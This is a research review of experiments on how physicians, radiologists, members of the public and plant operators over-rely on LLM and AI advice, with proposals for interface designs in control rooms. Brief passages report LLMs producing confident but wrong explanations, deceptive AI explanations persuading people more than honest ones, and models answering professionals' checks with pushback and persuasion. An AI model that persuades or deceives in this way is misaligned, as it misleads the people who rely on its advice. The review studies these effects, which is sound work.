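Qazi and colleagues show that physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training were still misled by an LLM's mistakes. They can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had completed it. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points, the same number, or even fewer if the training made physicians more willing to consult ChatGPT. An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had training in AI.

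To measure the effect of training, researchers would randomly assign physicians to be trained at the start of the trial or after it ends, then give half of each group advice with planted errors. The benefit of training would be how much the errors lower untrained physicians' performance minus how much they lower trained physicians' performance.

Such a trial would have to be much larger. In Skitka's experiment, training students about over-reliance cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third. If AI-literacy training did the same for physicians, untrained physicians would lose about 21 points to the errors, compared with 14 for trained ones. Judging by the precision of Qazi's results, a trial would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting that seven-point benefit, more than five times as many as took part in Qazi's trial.

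The content of the training also matters. Skitka's successful version dealt specifically with over-reliance. Qazi's physicians spent part of their course on writing prompts, which could not help them because the researchers supplied the recommendations. A course of the same length with more practice at finding errors might do better.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

If training is not enough, hospitals could have physicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. The AI was an image classifier, and on average it was wrong for two or three of the 12.

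The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of two orders.

- Physicians in the human-first group diagnosed each photograph alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis and could revise their own.
- Physicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's diagnosis with the photograph and gave an answer. The AI's diagnosis then disappeared, and they reconsidered.

Both groups therefore made two decisions about every photograph, so a second look alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

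The order made no clear difference to accuracy. The human-first group's final accuracy was 2 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 5 points higher. The researchers also counted "deferential" physicians, who were never right about a photograph when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who received an LLM-written explanation with the AI's advice, the deferential share was 19 points higher in the AI-first group. But each group in this comparison had only about 19 physicians, so the gap amounts to three or four people. After adjustment for factors such as age and experience, it was 12 points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15).

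*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's announcement, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that clinicians who saw the AI's answer first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it". The preprint's statistics support only the conclusion that they may have become more likely to defer.

The count of deferential physicians is also a poor measure of deference. The photographs were hard to diagnose, and without the AI the physicians' top diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 74% chance of misdiagnosing every one of the two or three photographs where the AI was wrong, and would then be counted as deferential.

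The same low starting point weakens the study's most reassuring result, that wrong AI diagnoses barely changed physicians' accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), an account from MIT, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors. But wrong advice can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right. In the whole human-first group, the AI would have contradicted a physician's correct first answer only about 20 times. When the first answer was already wrong, switching to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have affected accuracy. Members of the public in the same study had an easier task, on which they were right about 70% of the time, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy substantially.

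Xu and colleagues tried to account for the task's difficulty by also giving it to 320 medical students, and found more deferential participants among them than among the physicians. This is some evidence that expertise helps, but students know less, so they are also more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong, even without its influence. A better test would use photographs that most physicians diagnose correctly alone, and count how often they make the AI's specific mistake under each order.

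### Explanations that physicians can follow

The physicians in the dermatology study saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms. Some saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, a set of similar photographs, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. Showing only the diagnosis and confidence raised accuracy the most, by about 26 points, and adding the written explanation raised it the least, by about 18, but the difference was not significant.

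The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reasons for that diagnosis. Its written explanations were therefore unlikely to reveal when the diagnosis was wrong.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations in which the LLM made the diagnosis itself. In an online experiment, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real patients. They saw a short description and one or two scans, had no time limit, and typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from options. One group had no LLM. The other three saw uncorrected advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

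- The standard format gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- The list format ranked five possible diagnoses and briefly justified each.
- The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis and the reasoning that led to it.

| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no LLM | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 of 20 cases | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
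| List of five | 13 of 20 cases | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 cases | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover all cases, whether GPT-4's explanation was correct or incorrect. A radiologist "followed" the list if they gave the first diagnosis on it.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify errors, but the last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard format, which gave hardly any explanation. The advantage over the standard format seems to have come from cases where GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists were at least as willing to accept its correct diagnoses.

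A further analysis makes it less certain that the format itself helped. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the LLM's support mattered most.

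The list of five diagnoses is the most worrying format. Doctors make such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but these radiologists mostly accepted the first item even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list also looks complete, which makes people less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it.

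Part of the difference between the formats may come from the cases. GPT-4 made mistakes on seven cases in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, and the mistakes in the list format might have been harder to recognise. Planting the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats would remove this problem. The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis would have reached it alone. Giving the same cases to the group without an LLM would show how often radiologists reach those diagnoses without advice.

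Even with step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists were less accurate on average than GPT-4 alone, so none of the formats met Schemmer and colleagues' standard that a person using an aid should outperform both the person alone and the aid alone.

### From written cases to cockpits and control rooms

Qazi's trial is the clearest evidence that qualified experts follow an LLM's mistakes even when they know it can be wrong, have time to think and are free to ignore it. There is no obvious reason why pilots or plant operators would be immune. It is much harder to infer how often they would follow such mistakes, partly because we don't know how often they would consult an LLM. About 70% of the physicians, who sat at a desk with 12 minutes per patient, consulted ChatGPT, but only two of the 11 pilots who had an LLM available at Telluride used it.

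The 14-point difference applies only when half the advice contains errors. If an assistant were wrong in one case in 20 and each error did the same harm as in the trial, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, which an employer would struggle to notice in overall performance. Each error might also do more harm when errors are rare, because an operator may go weeks without seeing one, whereas a physician who spots a mistake in the first two cases has a reason to check the other four. Experiments on airport X-ray screening provide better evidence about the effect of error frequency.

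A written case contains all the evidence the physician will get about the patient, whereas the evidence in a control room changes by the minute. The operator can check a valve's position, but she has to find that evidence herself, among other alarms, and the advice may direct her attention elsewhere. The simulated consultations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* are closer to the operator's situation, because the AI made suggestions aloud while physicians were still questioning the patient. That study also found signs of over-reliance.

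The physicians may have checked the model's diagnoses less than they would for a real patient, because a mistake would have harmed no one. Or they may have checked them more, because they knew that researchers would score their answers. An experiment with written cases cannot settle this, but records from working clinics can help.

The results on format matter for control rooms, where a decision aid often ranks the likely causes of an alarm. If operators behave like the radiologists, they will tend to accept the first cause on the list even when it is wrong and four others are listed below it. A designer could easily test this in a training simulator by putting the true cause second.

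The case for making operators commit to a diagnosis before they see the assistant's is weaker than the announcements about the dermatology study suggest. Committing first could also make the assistant's suggestions less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all if they arrived later. An operator with ten minutes to act might reasonably type a few words about the likely cause before reading the answer, but a crew with an engine on fire might not have time.

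## How the wording of an answer changes reliance

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's advice in different formats also saw different mistakes, so it was hard to tell how much the format mattered. Larger experiments avoid this problem by giving people the same answer and changing one feature of the text around it. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, answering questions outside their work for a few dollars. The results suggest why wording changes reliance, but not how often a pilot or plant operator would follow a wrong answer.

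### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included a one-paragraph explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking real LLMs why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

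| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The comparison between rows is more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

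People seem to have been unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. When the answer was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues even found deceptive AI explanations more persuasive than honest ones.

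Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When participants opened a link after a wrong answer, they still accepted the answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% when they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the sources may not explain all of the difference. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, but some participants said that links made an answer more credible, so an assistant that cites irrelevant or invented documents could increase over-reliance.

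Being watched may also make people check more. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. They opened sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the main experiment. The two studies differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that thinking aloud made the pilots in the Hanover scenario more careful.

At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources would increase the number of correct decisions if the assistant were right more than about 57% of the time. But it would also lead people to accept more of the assistant's errors. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, leaving the explanation out is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of advice about a reactor, but it would not be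 true of advice about where to find a form.

### Contradictions and follow-up questions

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

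In the preliminary study, questioning the assistant rarely changed people's answers and raised their confidence more often than it lowered it. The 16 participants tried each question a second time, with suggested prompts such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 attempts, and their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. Professionals may face the same problem. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research in which professionals tried to validate LLMs' answers and the models responded with pushback and persuasion.

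### Explaining a recommendation to reject

Few experiments on explanations have included people with experience of the task. One exception is *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject each project, and others saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

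Accounts of the result differ. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators who worked alone. Explanations made people comply more with the AI but did not improve their decisions more than the plain recommendation did. An August 2026 summary by the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, goes further, reporting that adding an explanation removed the improvement. Both accounts imply that the explanations made the AI more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions better.

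The LLM's explanations had the most influence when it recommended rejecting a project. According to Okoone, evaluators who read them let fewer weak projects through but also rejected more promising ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the explanations influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

Four experts judged which projects were "weak" or "promising", since nobody could know which would succeed. The evaluators also had no instrument to consult, so a well-written argument may have influenced them more than it would influence operators in a control room. But operators receive similar advice when an assistant recommends dismissing an alarm as false. An explanation could give a busy operator a respectable reason to dismiss the alarm, which is already the easiest option.

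### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

Bo and colleagues had 400 participants estimate the contents of jars and answer two difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test. For the reasoning questions, GPT-4o's advice came in one of four forms. One group saw the advice alone, and the second saw it with a reminder to verify it. The third saw it with the words where model uncertainty was highest shown in pink or red, and the fourth saw an argument without a stated conclusion.

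The researchers measured how often people followed helpful and unhelpful advice when it differed from their first answer. These are the results for the reasoning questions.

| Form of advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Rejected helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Conclusion left out | 37% | 42% |

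The reminder reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. The other two changes reduced over-reliance more, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. That increase was not statistically significant.

The evidence for the reminder is weak. On one task, it significantly improved the ratio between following helpful and unhelpful advice (*p* = 0.04), but neither column of the table changed significantly alone. It did not significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the contents of jars. The researchers tested three changes on two tasks. If none had any effect and the six tests were independent, chance would still produce at least one improvement this strong about 22% of the time.

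It might also stop working with repetition. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. A constant "Verify" did not help Skitka's students resist wrong instructions.

Leaving out the conclusion had a different drawback. In the jar task, people had to finish GPT-4o's calculation to learn its recommendation, and many did not. Only 67% moved their estimate towards helpful advice at all, compared with 91% of those who saw the advice in full. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, and an operator with two other alarms to handle might not have that time.

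### Marking doubtful figures

The highlighting in that experiment depended on the probability the model assigned to each word. But a word can have a low probability simply because several others would work equally well. Numbers suit this kind of marking better, because changing a number changes the claim.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested marked numbers with people choosing delivery vehicles. Participants had to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first of two experiments, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an LLM. In the last comparison, which included a car whose cargo space the LLM tended to get wrong, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the LLM. All 27 people who received a wrong answer from the LLM followed it,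 and none asked again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM. For one group, the system marked a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For another, it also marked the remaining numbers green. On the comparison that the LLM tended to get wrong, accuracy was 26% without marks, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. Most people who saw the marks asked at least one more question before deciding, whereas most of those without marks decided after one.

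This is a large improvement, but the experiment's setup made the marks more likely to help. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one about the difficult pair, so its errors usually appeared in red and asking again usually produced the right number. A real assistant can be confident and wrong, and may repeat its mistake when asked again. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but it doesn't establish that the model's confidence provides one.

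If the marks miss too many errors, they could do more harm than good. Suppose people choose correctly 55% of the time when a wrong number is marked red, but always accept a wrong number that isn't. The system would then have to mark about half of all wrong numbers red just to match the 26% accuracy that people achieved with no marks. People would probably catch some unmarked errors, so the true threshold should be lower, but green marks on wrong numbers could be especially misleading.

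### A friendly tone and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

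The friendly tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreement to 67%. It had a similar effect on right answers, though this was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). The tone therefore seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, without making them worse at recognising errors.

Neither the chatbot's tone nor the correctness of its answers made a significant difference to whether people checked them. This depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. If operators divide in the same way, an average checking rate of 50% could mean that half check everything and the other half check nothing. Six questions in one sitting are too few to establish that these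 are lasting habits.

Visiting more AI sources predicted better accuracy, but visiting more ordinary web pages did not. The benefit of AI sources was clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, consulting them made no significant difference, so the result doesn't show that asking a second LLM helps people catch a chatbot's mistakes. Web pages were an unusually poor check in this experiment because Yazan and colleagues had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. Someone who looked online could easily find a page that repeated the mistake.

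### When to explain

If explanations help people accept right answers but also make wrong ones more persuasive, an assistant could offer them selectively. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on predictions about people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Showing GPT-4's analysis of every factor behind a prediction did not significantly improve people's decisions. Another system chose which analyses to show, using data on how earlier participants had reacted. It showed fewer analyses, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

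In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested selective explanations on doctors as well as the public. The doctors diagnosed 30 fictitious patients, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After each case they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low, compared with 40% if it was higher.

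The researchers then had the AI add reasons why it might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy among both doctors and the public. When trust was below 5, explanations supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. In a test with the public only, a ten-second pause before people could accept advice also helped when their trust was high.

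These results are promising, but each group had only about 20 doctors, recruited online. The method would also be hard to copy in a control room, because operators seldom learn the right answer immediately after each decision and would soon tire of rating their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people used the AI, but could not do so accurately enough.

### What designers could try with operators

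For operators, the most promising change is to put independent evidence beside the claim it supports. In the chemical plant, an answer that blamed the strainer could appear next to the live position of the control valve and the name of the unit that the cited procedure covers. The operator would not have to open a link, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened one. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people see the evidence first.

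Designers could also have software compare the assistant's statements with the plant's instruments and mark any disagreement in red. This check would not depend on the model's confidence, so it could catch confident errors. The software could also check for contradictions within an answer. The assistant could include the best reason to doubt its diagnosis, perhaps only when it recommends an action that would be hard to reverse, since people may stop reading a warning that appears every time. A neutral tone would take no extra effort, although it might make operators slightly less willing to accept good advice.

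Of the effects in this section, only those of explanations and reasons to doubt the AI have been tested on experts (the project evaluators and the doctors). The experiments on sources, contradictions, reminders, coloured marks and tone used members of the public. Operators might notice contradictions the public missed, because they know which readings are plausible. But they might dismiss a red mark if they were confident they could spot an error themselves.

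In a training simulator, researchers could give operators the same wrong diagnosis with and without the valve position beside it, and include enough correct diagnoses to measure under-reliance too. Otherwise, a display that made operators reject every diagnosis would appear to be a complete success.

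## Control rooms in chemical and nuclear plants

An operator who doubts an assistant's advice can often check it from her chair, because the control room displays much of the evidence. She still has to know which instrument to look at and check it before she acts.

### Where advice enters an abnormal event

Suppose the pressure falls in a methanol tank at a chemical plant. Nitrogen fills the space above the liquid, and as pumps draw methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in. If the pressure drops too far, the tank can draw in air or implode. The operator's response has five steps, and an LLM could advise on any of them.

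| Step | What the operator does | What an LLM could offer | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Notices the low-pressure alarm and judges its urgency | A judgement that the alarm is minor | The pressure trend or a second gauge |
| Diagnosis | Works out why the pressure is falling | A likely cause | The nitrogen flow and valve position |
| Procedure | Finds the written instructions | A summary of the steps | The procedure itself |
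| Action | Takes manual control of the nitrogen valve | A recommended setting | The range in the procedure, then the tank's response |
| Crew check | Asks a colleague to confirm | A summary for the colleague | The colleague's own look at the instruments |

The later steps can all fail to catch an early mistake. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator may correctly follow every step of a genuine procedure for the wrong fault. The tank's response would reveal the mistake, but only after she has acted. The crew check would also fail if her colleague read the assistant's summary instead of the nitrogen flow, because both people would be approving the action on the same evidence.

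### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on events like this one in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more form of support than the group before it.

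- The first group saw every alarm and used paper procedures.
- The second group had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
- The third group also had the procedures on screen.
- The fourth group also had AI recommendations. The aid detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave a shortened procedure adapted to the situation.

The aid was not an LLM. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), which used the same simulated plant, describes the aid as a combination of two models. One represents expert knowledge of the plant's physics, and the other learned which actions work by trying them in the simulation.

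Every participant faced three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic control of the tank's pressure failed, so they had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to regulate the pump while switching to a backup that started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the fault, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

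The researchers took most of their measures from the simulator's logs, including how soon participants took manual control, how long the plant took to recover, how close participants' settings were to the middle of the recommended range, and how many alarms they acknowledged. The logs also recorded how many plant displays they opened and, for the two groups with on-screen procedures, how many procedures. The analysis covered 87 participants. Comparing the fourth group with the third shows what the AI recommendations added.

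| Scenario | Significant differences with AI recommendations | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened | Failures, accuracy of settings, displays opened |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, milder consequences | Failures, procedures opened, displays opened |
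| Reactor cooling fails | More alarms acknowledged | Failures, speed, accuracy of settings, displays opened |

The aid clearly helped people recover faster in the two easier scenarios. It did not significantly reduce failures in any scenario, although almost everyone succeeded in the easiest one with or without it. In the hardest scenario, its only significant effect was on acknowledged alarms. This effect is hard to interpret because, as Amazu and colleagues suggest, acknowledging many alarms can mean a person has not recognised the critical one.

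The only significant reduction in failures came from filtering the alarms in the hardest scenario (*p* = 0.034). Even this is weak evidence, because it was one of nine comparisons of failures. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 27% of the time.

Amazu and colleagues also built two statistical models of success, and these disagree about the AI group in the hardest scenario.

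| Support | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and AI recommendations | 31% | 45% |

The disagreement probably comes from how the models treat the groups. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, which assumes that each added form of support shifts the odds of success in the same direction, so it could hardly have shown that filtered alarms helped and the AI did harm. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but each of its estimates depends on only about 20 people. Neither model establishes whether the AI helped or hindered when the alarms came all at once.

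The Bayesian network identified 78% of the failures from the logs alone. Its best predictor was the total number of alarms, but a failing plant sets off more alarms, so the model may partly be detecting failures that have already begun. That would make it less useful for warning a supervisor that an operator is in trouble.

This analysis treats workload only as a predictor. People who reported a higher workload were more likely to fail, and those who felt more aware of the situation were less likely to. Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without the aid more directly, using questionnaires, smartwatches and eye tracking with 47 participants. They found that the aid reduced perceived workload. Their summary also reports greater awareness of the situation, but they warn that the aid could reduce awareness and lead to over-reliance.

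### Why good results with sound advice are not enough

None of the three scenarios included a deliberately wrong recommendation, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance. Its main measure of success could even improve as over-reliance grew. Suppose half the participants spend 20 seconds checking the nitrogen flow before they follow a sound recommendation, while the other half follow it at once. Everyone succeeds, and those who skip the check recover 20 seconds sooner. If the rest stopped checking too, the group's average recovery time would fall by 10 seconds, but the plant would lose a safeguard, and that loss would show only when a recommendation was wrong.

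The logs show that in the easiest scenario, people with AI recommendations opened fewer procedures than the group without them. This could mean that the aid had already given them the right steps or that they accepted its steps without checking. They opened about as many plant displays as the other group, which is mildly reassuring, but the count doesn't show whether they opened the display that could have exposed an error, or whether they did so before acting.

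The researchers could have answered the question with a small change to the experiment, by having the aid recommend a nitrogen setting outside the range in the written procedure. Participants could have caught the error by checking the procedure, and the simulator already recorded which procedures they opened and which settings they chose. The third group's choices would have shown how often people choose such a setting without being told to.

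### A chat window or a dashboard

The formaldehyde study tested the right kind of task, but its aid was not an LLM. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM on slower industrial work. They recruited 134 managers online, most of them in manufacturing, and gave each either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters. Both tools used the same data about machines, alarms and maintenance. The managers did three tasks of increasing difficulty, the first of which was to find the day of lowest consumption.

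| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot group was clearly faster than the dashboard group on the easy task, but that advantage disappeared in the other two. Its small lead in accuracy also disappeared by the hardest task. Figliè and colleagues suggest that comparing many figures is easier when they all stay visible than in a chat that shows one answer at a time. However, everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard group may have needed longer to learn their tool.

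The managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot in all three tasks, although the gap shrank by more than half between the easiest and the hardest. In the hardest task, the chatbot made the work feel easier without making them more accurate or faster. That could be a problem in a control room, because an operator who finds a diagnosis easy has less reason to suspect that it is wrong.

The study asked managers how likely they would be to act solely on what the chatbot or dashboard had told them, and found no significant difference between the two. Managers with the chatbot were more willing to act on its information after verifying it with another tool. These are statements of intention, which can differ from behavior. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine also said afterwards that a single warning was not enough. The study did not measure how often managers followed wrong answers,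 and the accuracy scores can't show this because they combine the chatbot's mistakes with the managers' own.

The results support keeping the plant displays in view beside any chat window in a control room. But the managers worked with a fixed set of past data, while an operator's figures change as she reads the answer.

### An LLM that explains a diagnosis made from physics

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have tried to prevent wrong diagnoses by having a separate program, rather than the LLM, diagnose faults. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected GPT-4 to PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults by comparing sensor readings with the laws of physics.

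To illustrate the method, suppose equal flows of liquid sodium pass through the two sides of a heat exchanger, and no heat escapes. The hot side cools from 300°C to 220°C while the cold side warms from 150°C to 230°C, so both change by 80 degrees. If the sensor at the hot outlet starts to read 10 degrees too high, the hot side seems to cool by only 70 degrees, which no longer matches the 80-degree rise on the cold side.

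One imbalance could have several causes, such as a fault in any of the four temperature sensors. PRO-AID therefore tests many equations, each depending on a different set of sensors and components. When a fault occurs, some equations no longer hold while others do, and PRO-AID looks for the fault that fits the whole pattern.

In the demonstration, staff at a sodium test facility added 10°C to one temperature sensor's reading. About a minute later, five equations no longer balanced, and the pattern matched a fault in that sensor. A separate program passed the diagnosis to GPT-4, together with a description of how the sensors, equations and faults were connected. GPT-4 named the right sensor, listed the five equations and explained why the other possible faults did not fit.

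An Argonne press release, quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, says that constraining the LLM in this way "acts to eliminate hallucinations", but a demonstration of only one fault cannot establish that.

GPT-4's answers were also less constrained when an operator asked about a particular sensor, because it then interpreted a set of statistics itself. For the faulty sensor, it reported that the average and the variability had risen and that the signal had become less random, and concluded that there might be a fault. It reported the same three changes for a healthy sensor, but concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right. The main difference was that the faulty sensor's readings had changed suddenly, but an operator who read only the second answer would have had little way to tell whether its conclusion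 followed from its evidence.

Argonne National Laboratory reports that PRO-AID has been used in studies with nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, but its account does not make clear whether those studies included the LLM.

### A chat interface for maintenance predictions

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory are adding an LLM to VIPER, software that helps nuclear plant staff predict when equipment will need maintenance. The laboratory developed VIPER with the power company PSEG, using the circulating water systems at two of PSEG's plant sites. Unlike PRO-AID, VIPER relies on machine learning, so staff may find its predictions harder to trace to a physical cause.

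Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, describe a proposed chat interface that would let staff ask what a prediction means or how the plant is running, and submit pictures such as plant schematics. They point out that a false answer could mislead staff who don't recognise it as false, and could make those who do trust the system less. They suggest having the LLM retrieve plant documents so that staff can compare its answers with an outside source.

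The same team was also testing whether colours that mark the LLM's confidence affect people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and planned to compare students with laboratory employees. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes using signal detection theory to compare people's trust in an LLM with its trustworthiness in nuclear work. A conference programme from the American Nuclear Society lists a heuristic evaluation of a maintenance chatbot, a method in which specialists usually check an interface against design principles. Such a check can find a confusing screen, but it can't measure how often an engineer would follow a wrong answer.

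No published trial seems to have given licensed nuclear operators deliberately wrong advice from an LLM. Yamani and colleagues found no research on the particular risks of nuclear operations in relation to trust in LLMs. An older experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, which Abbas and colleagues summarise, tested a non-LLM aid with 32 graduate students. The aid, which helped people identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

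### Whether grounding makes errors easier to catch

Connecting an LLM to physical models or plant documents, often called grounding, should make it err less often. It may also make the remaining errors easier to catch, depending on where they come from.

| Source of the error | Where an operator could find it |
|---|---|
| The LLM misreports PRO-AID's diagnosis | In PRO-AID's own output, if the screen shows it beside the answer |
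| The LLM misinterprets a sensor's statistics | In a graph of the sensor's readings |
| PRO-AID's model of the plant is out of date | Only in evidence from outside PRO-AID, such as a local gauge or a report from a worker at the equipment |

Grounding makes the first kind of error much easier to catch, because the operator can compare two short statements. The answer also names particular sensors, which gives her more to work with than a paragraph about strainers would. Dave and colleagues argue that operators naturally test whether a diagnosis fits its symptoms, and that the system can help by showing them the relevant information.

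An operator who tested the logic would not catch an error in the physical model, because the LLM would receive a wrong diagnosis with symptoms that fit it and would explain both clearly. The written explanations in the dermatology study had the same weakness.

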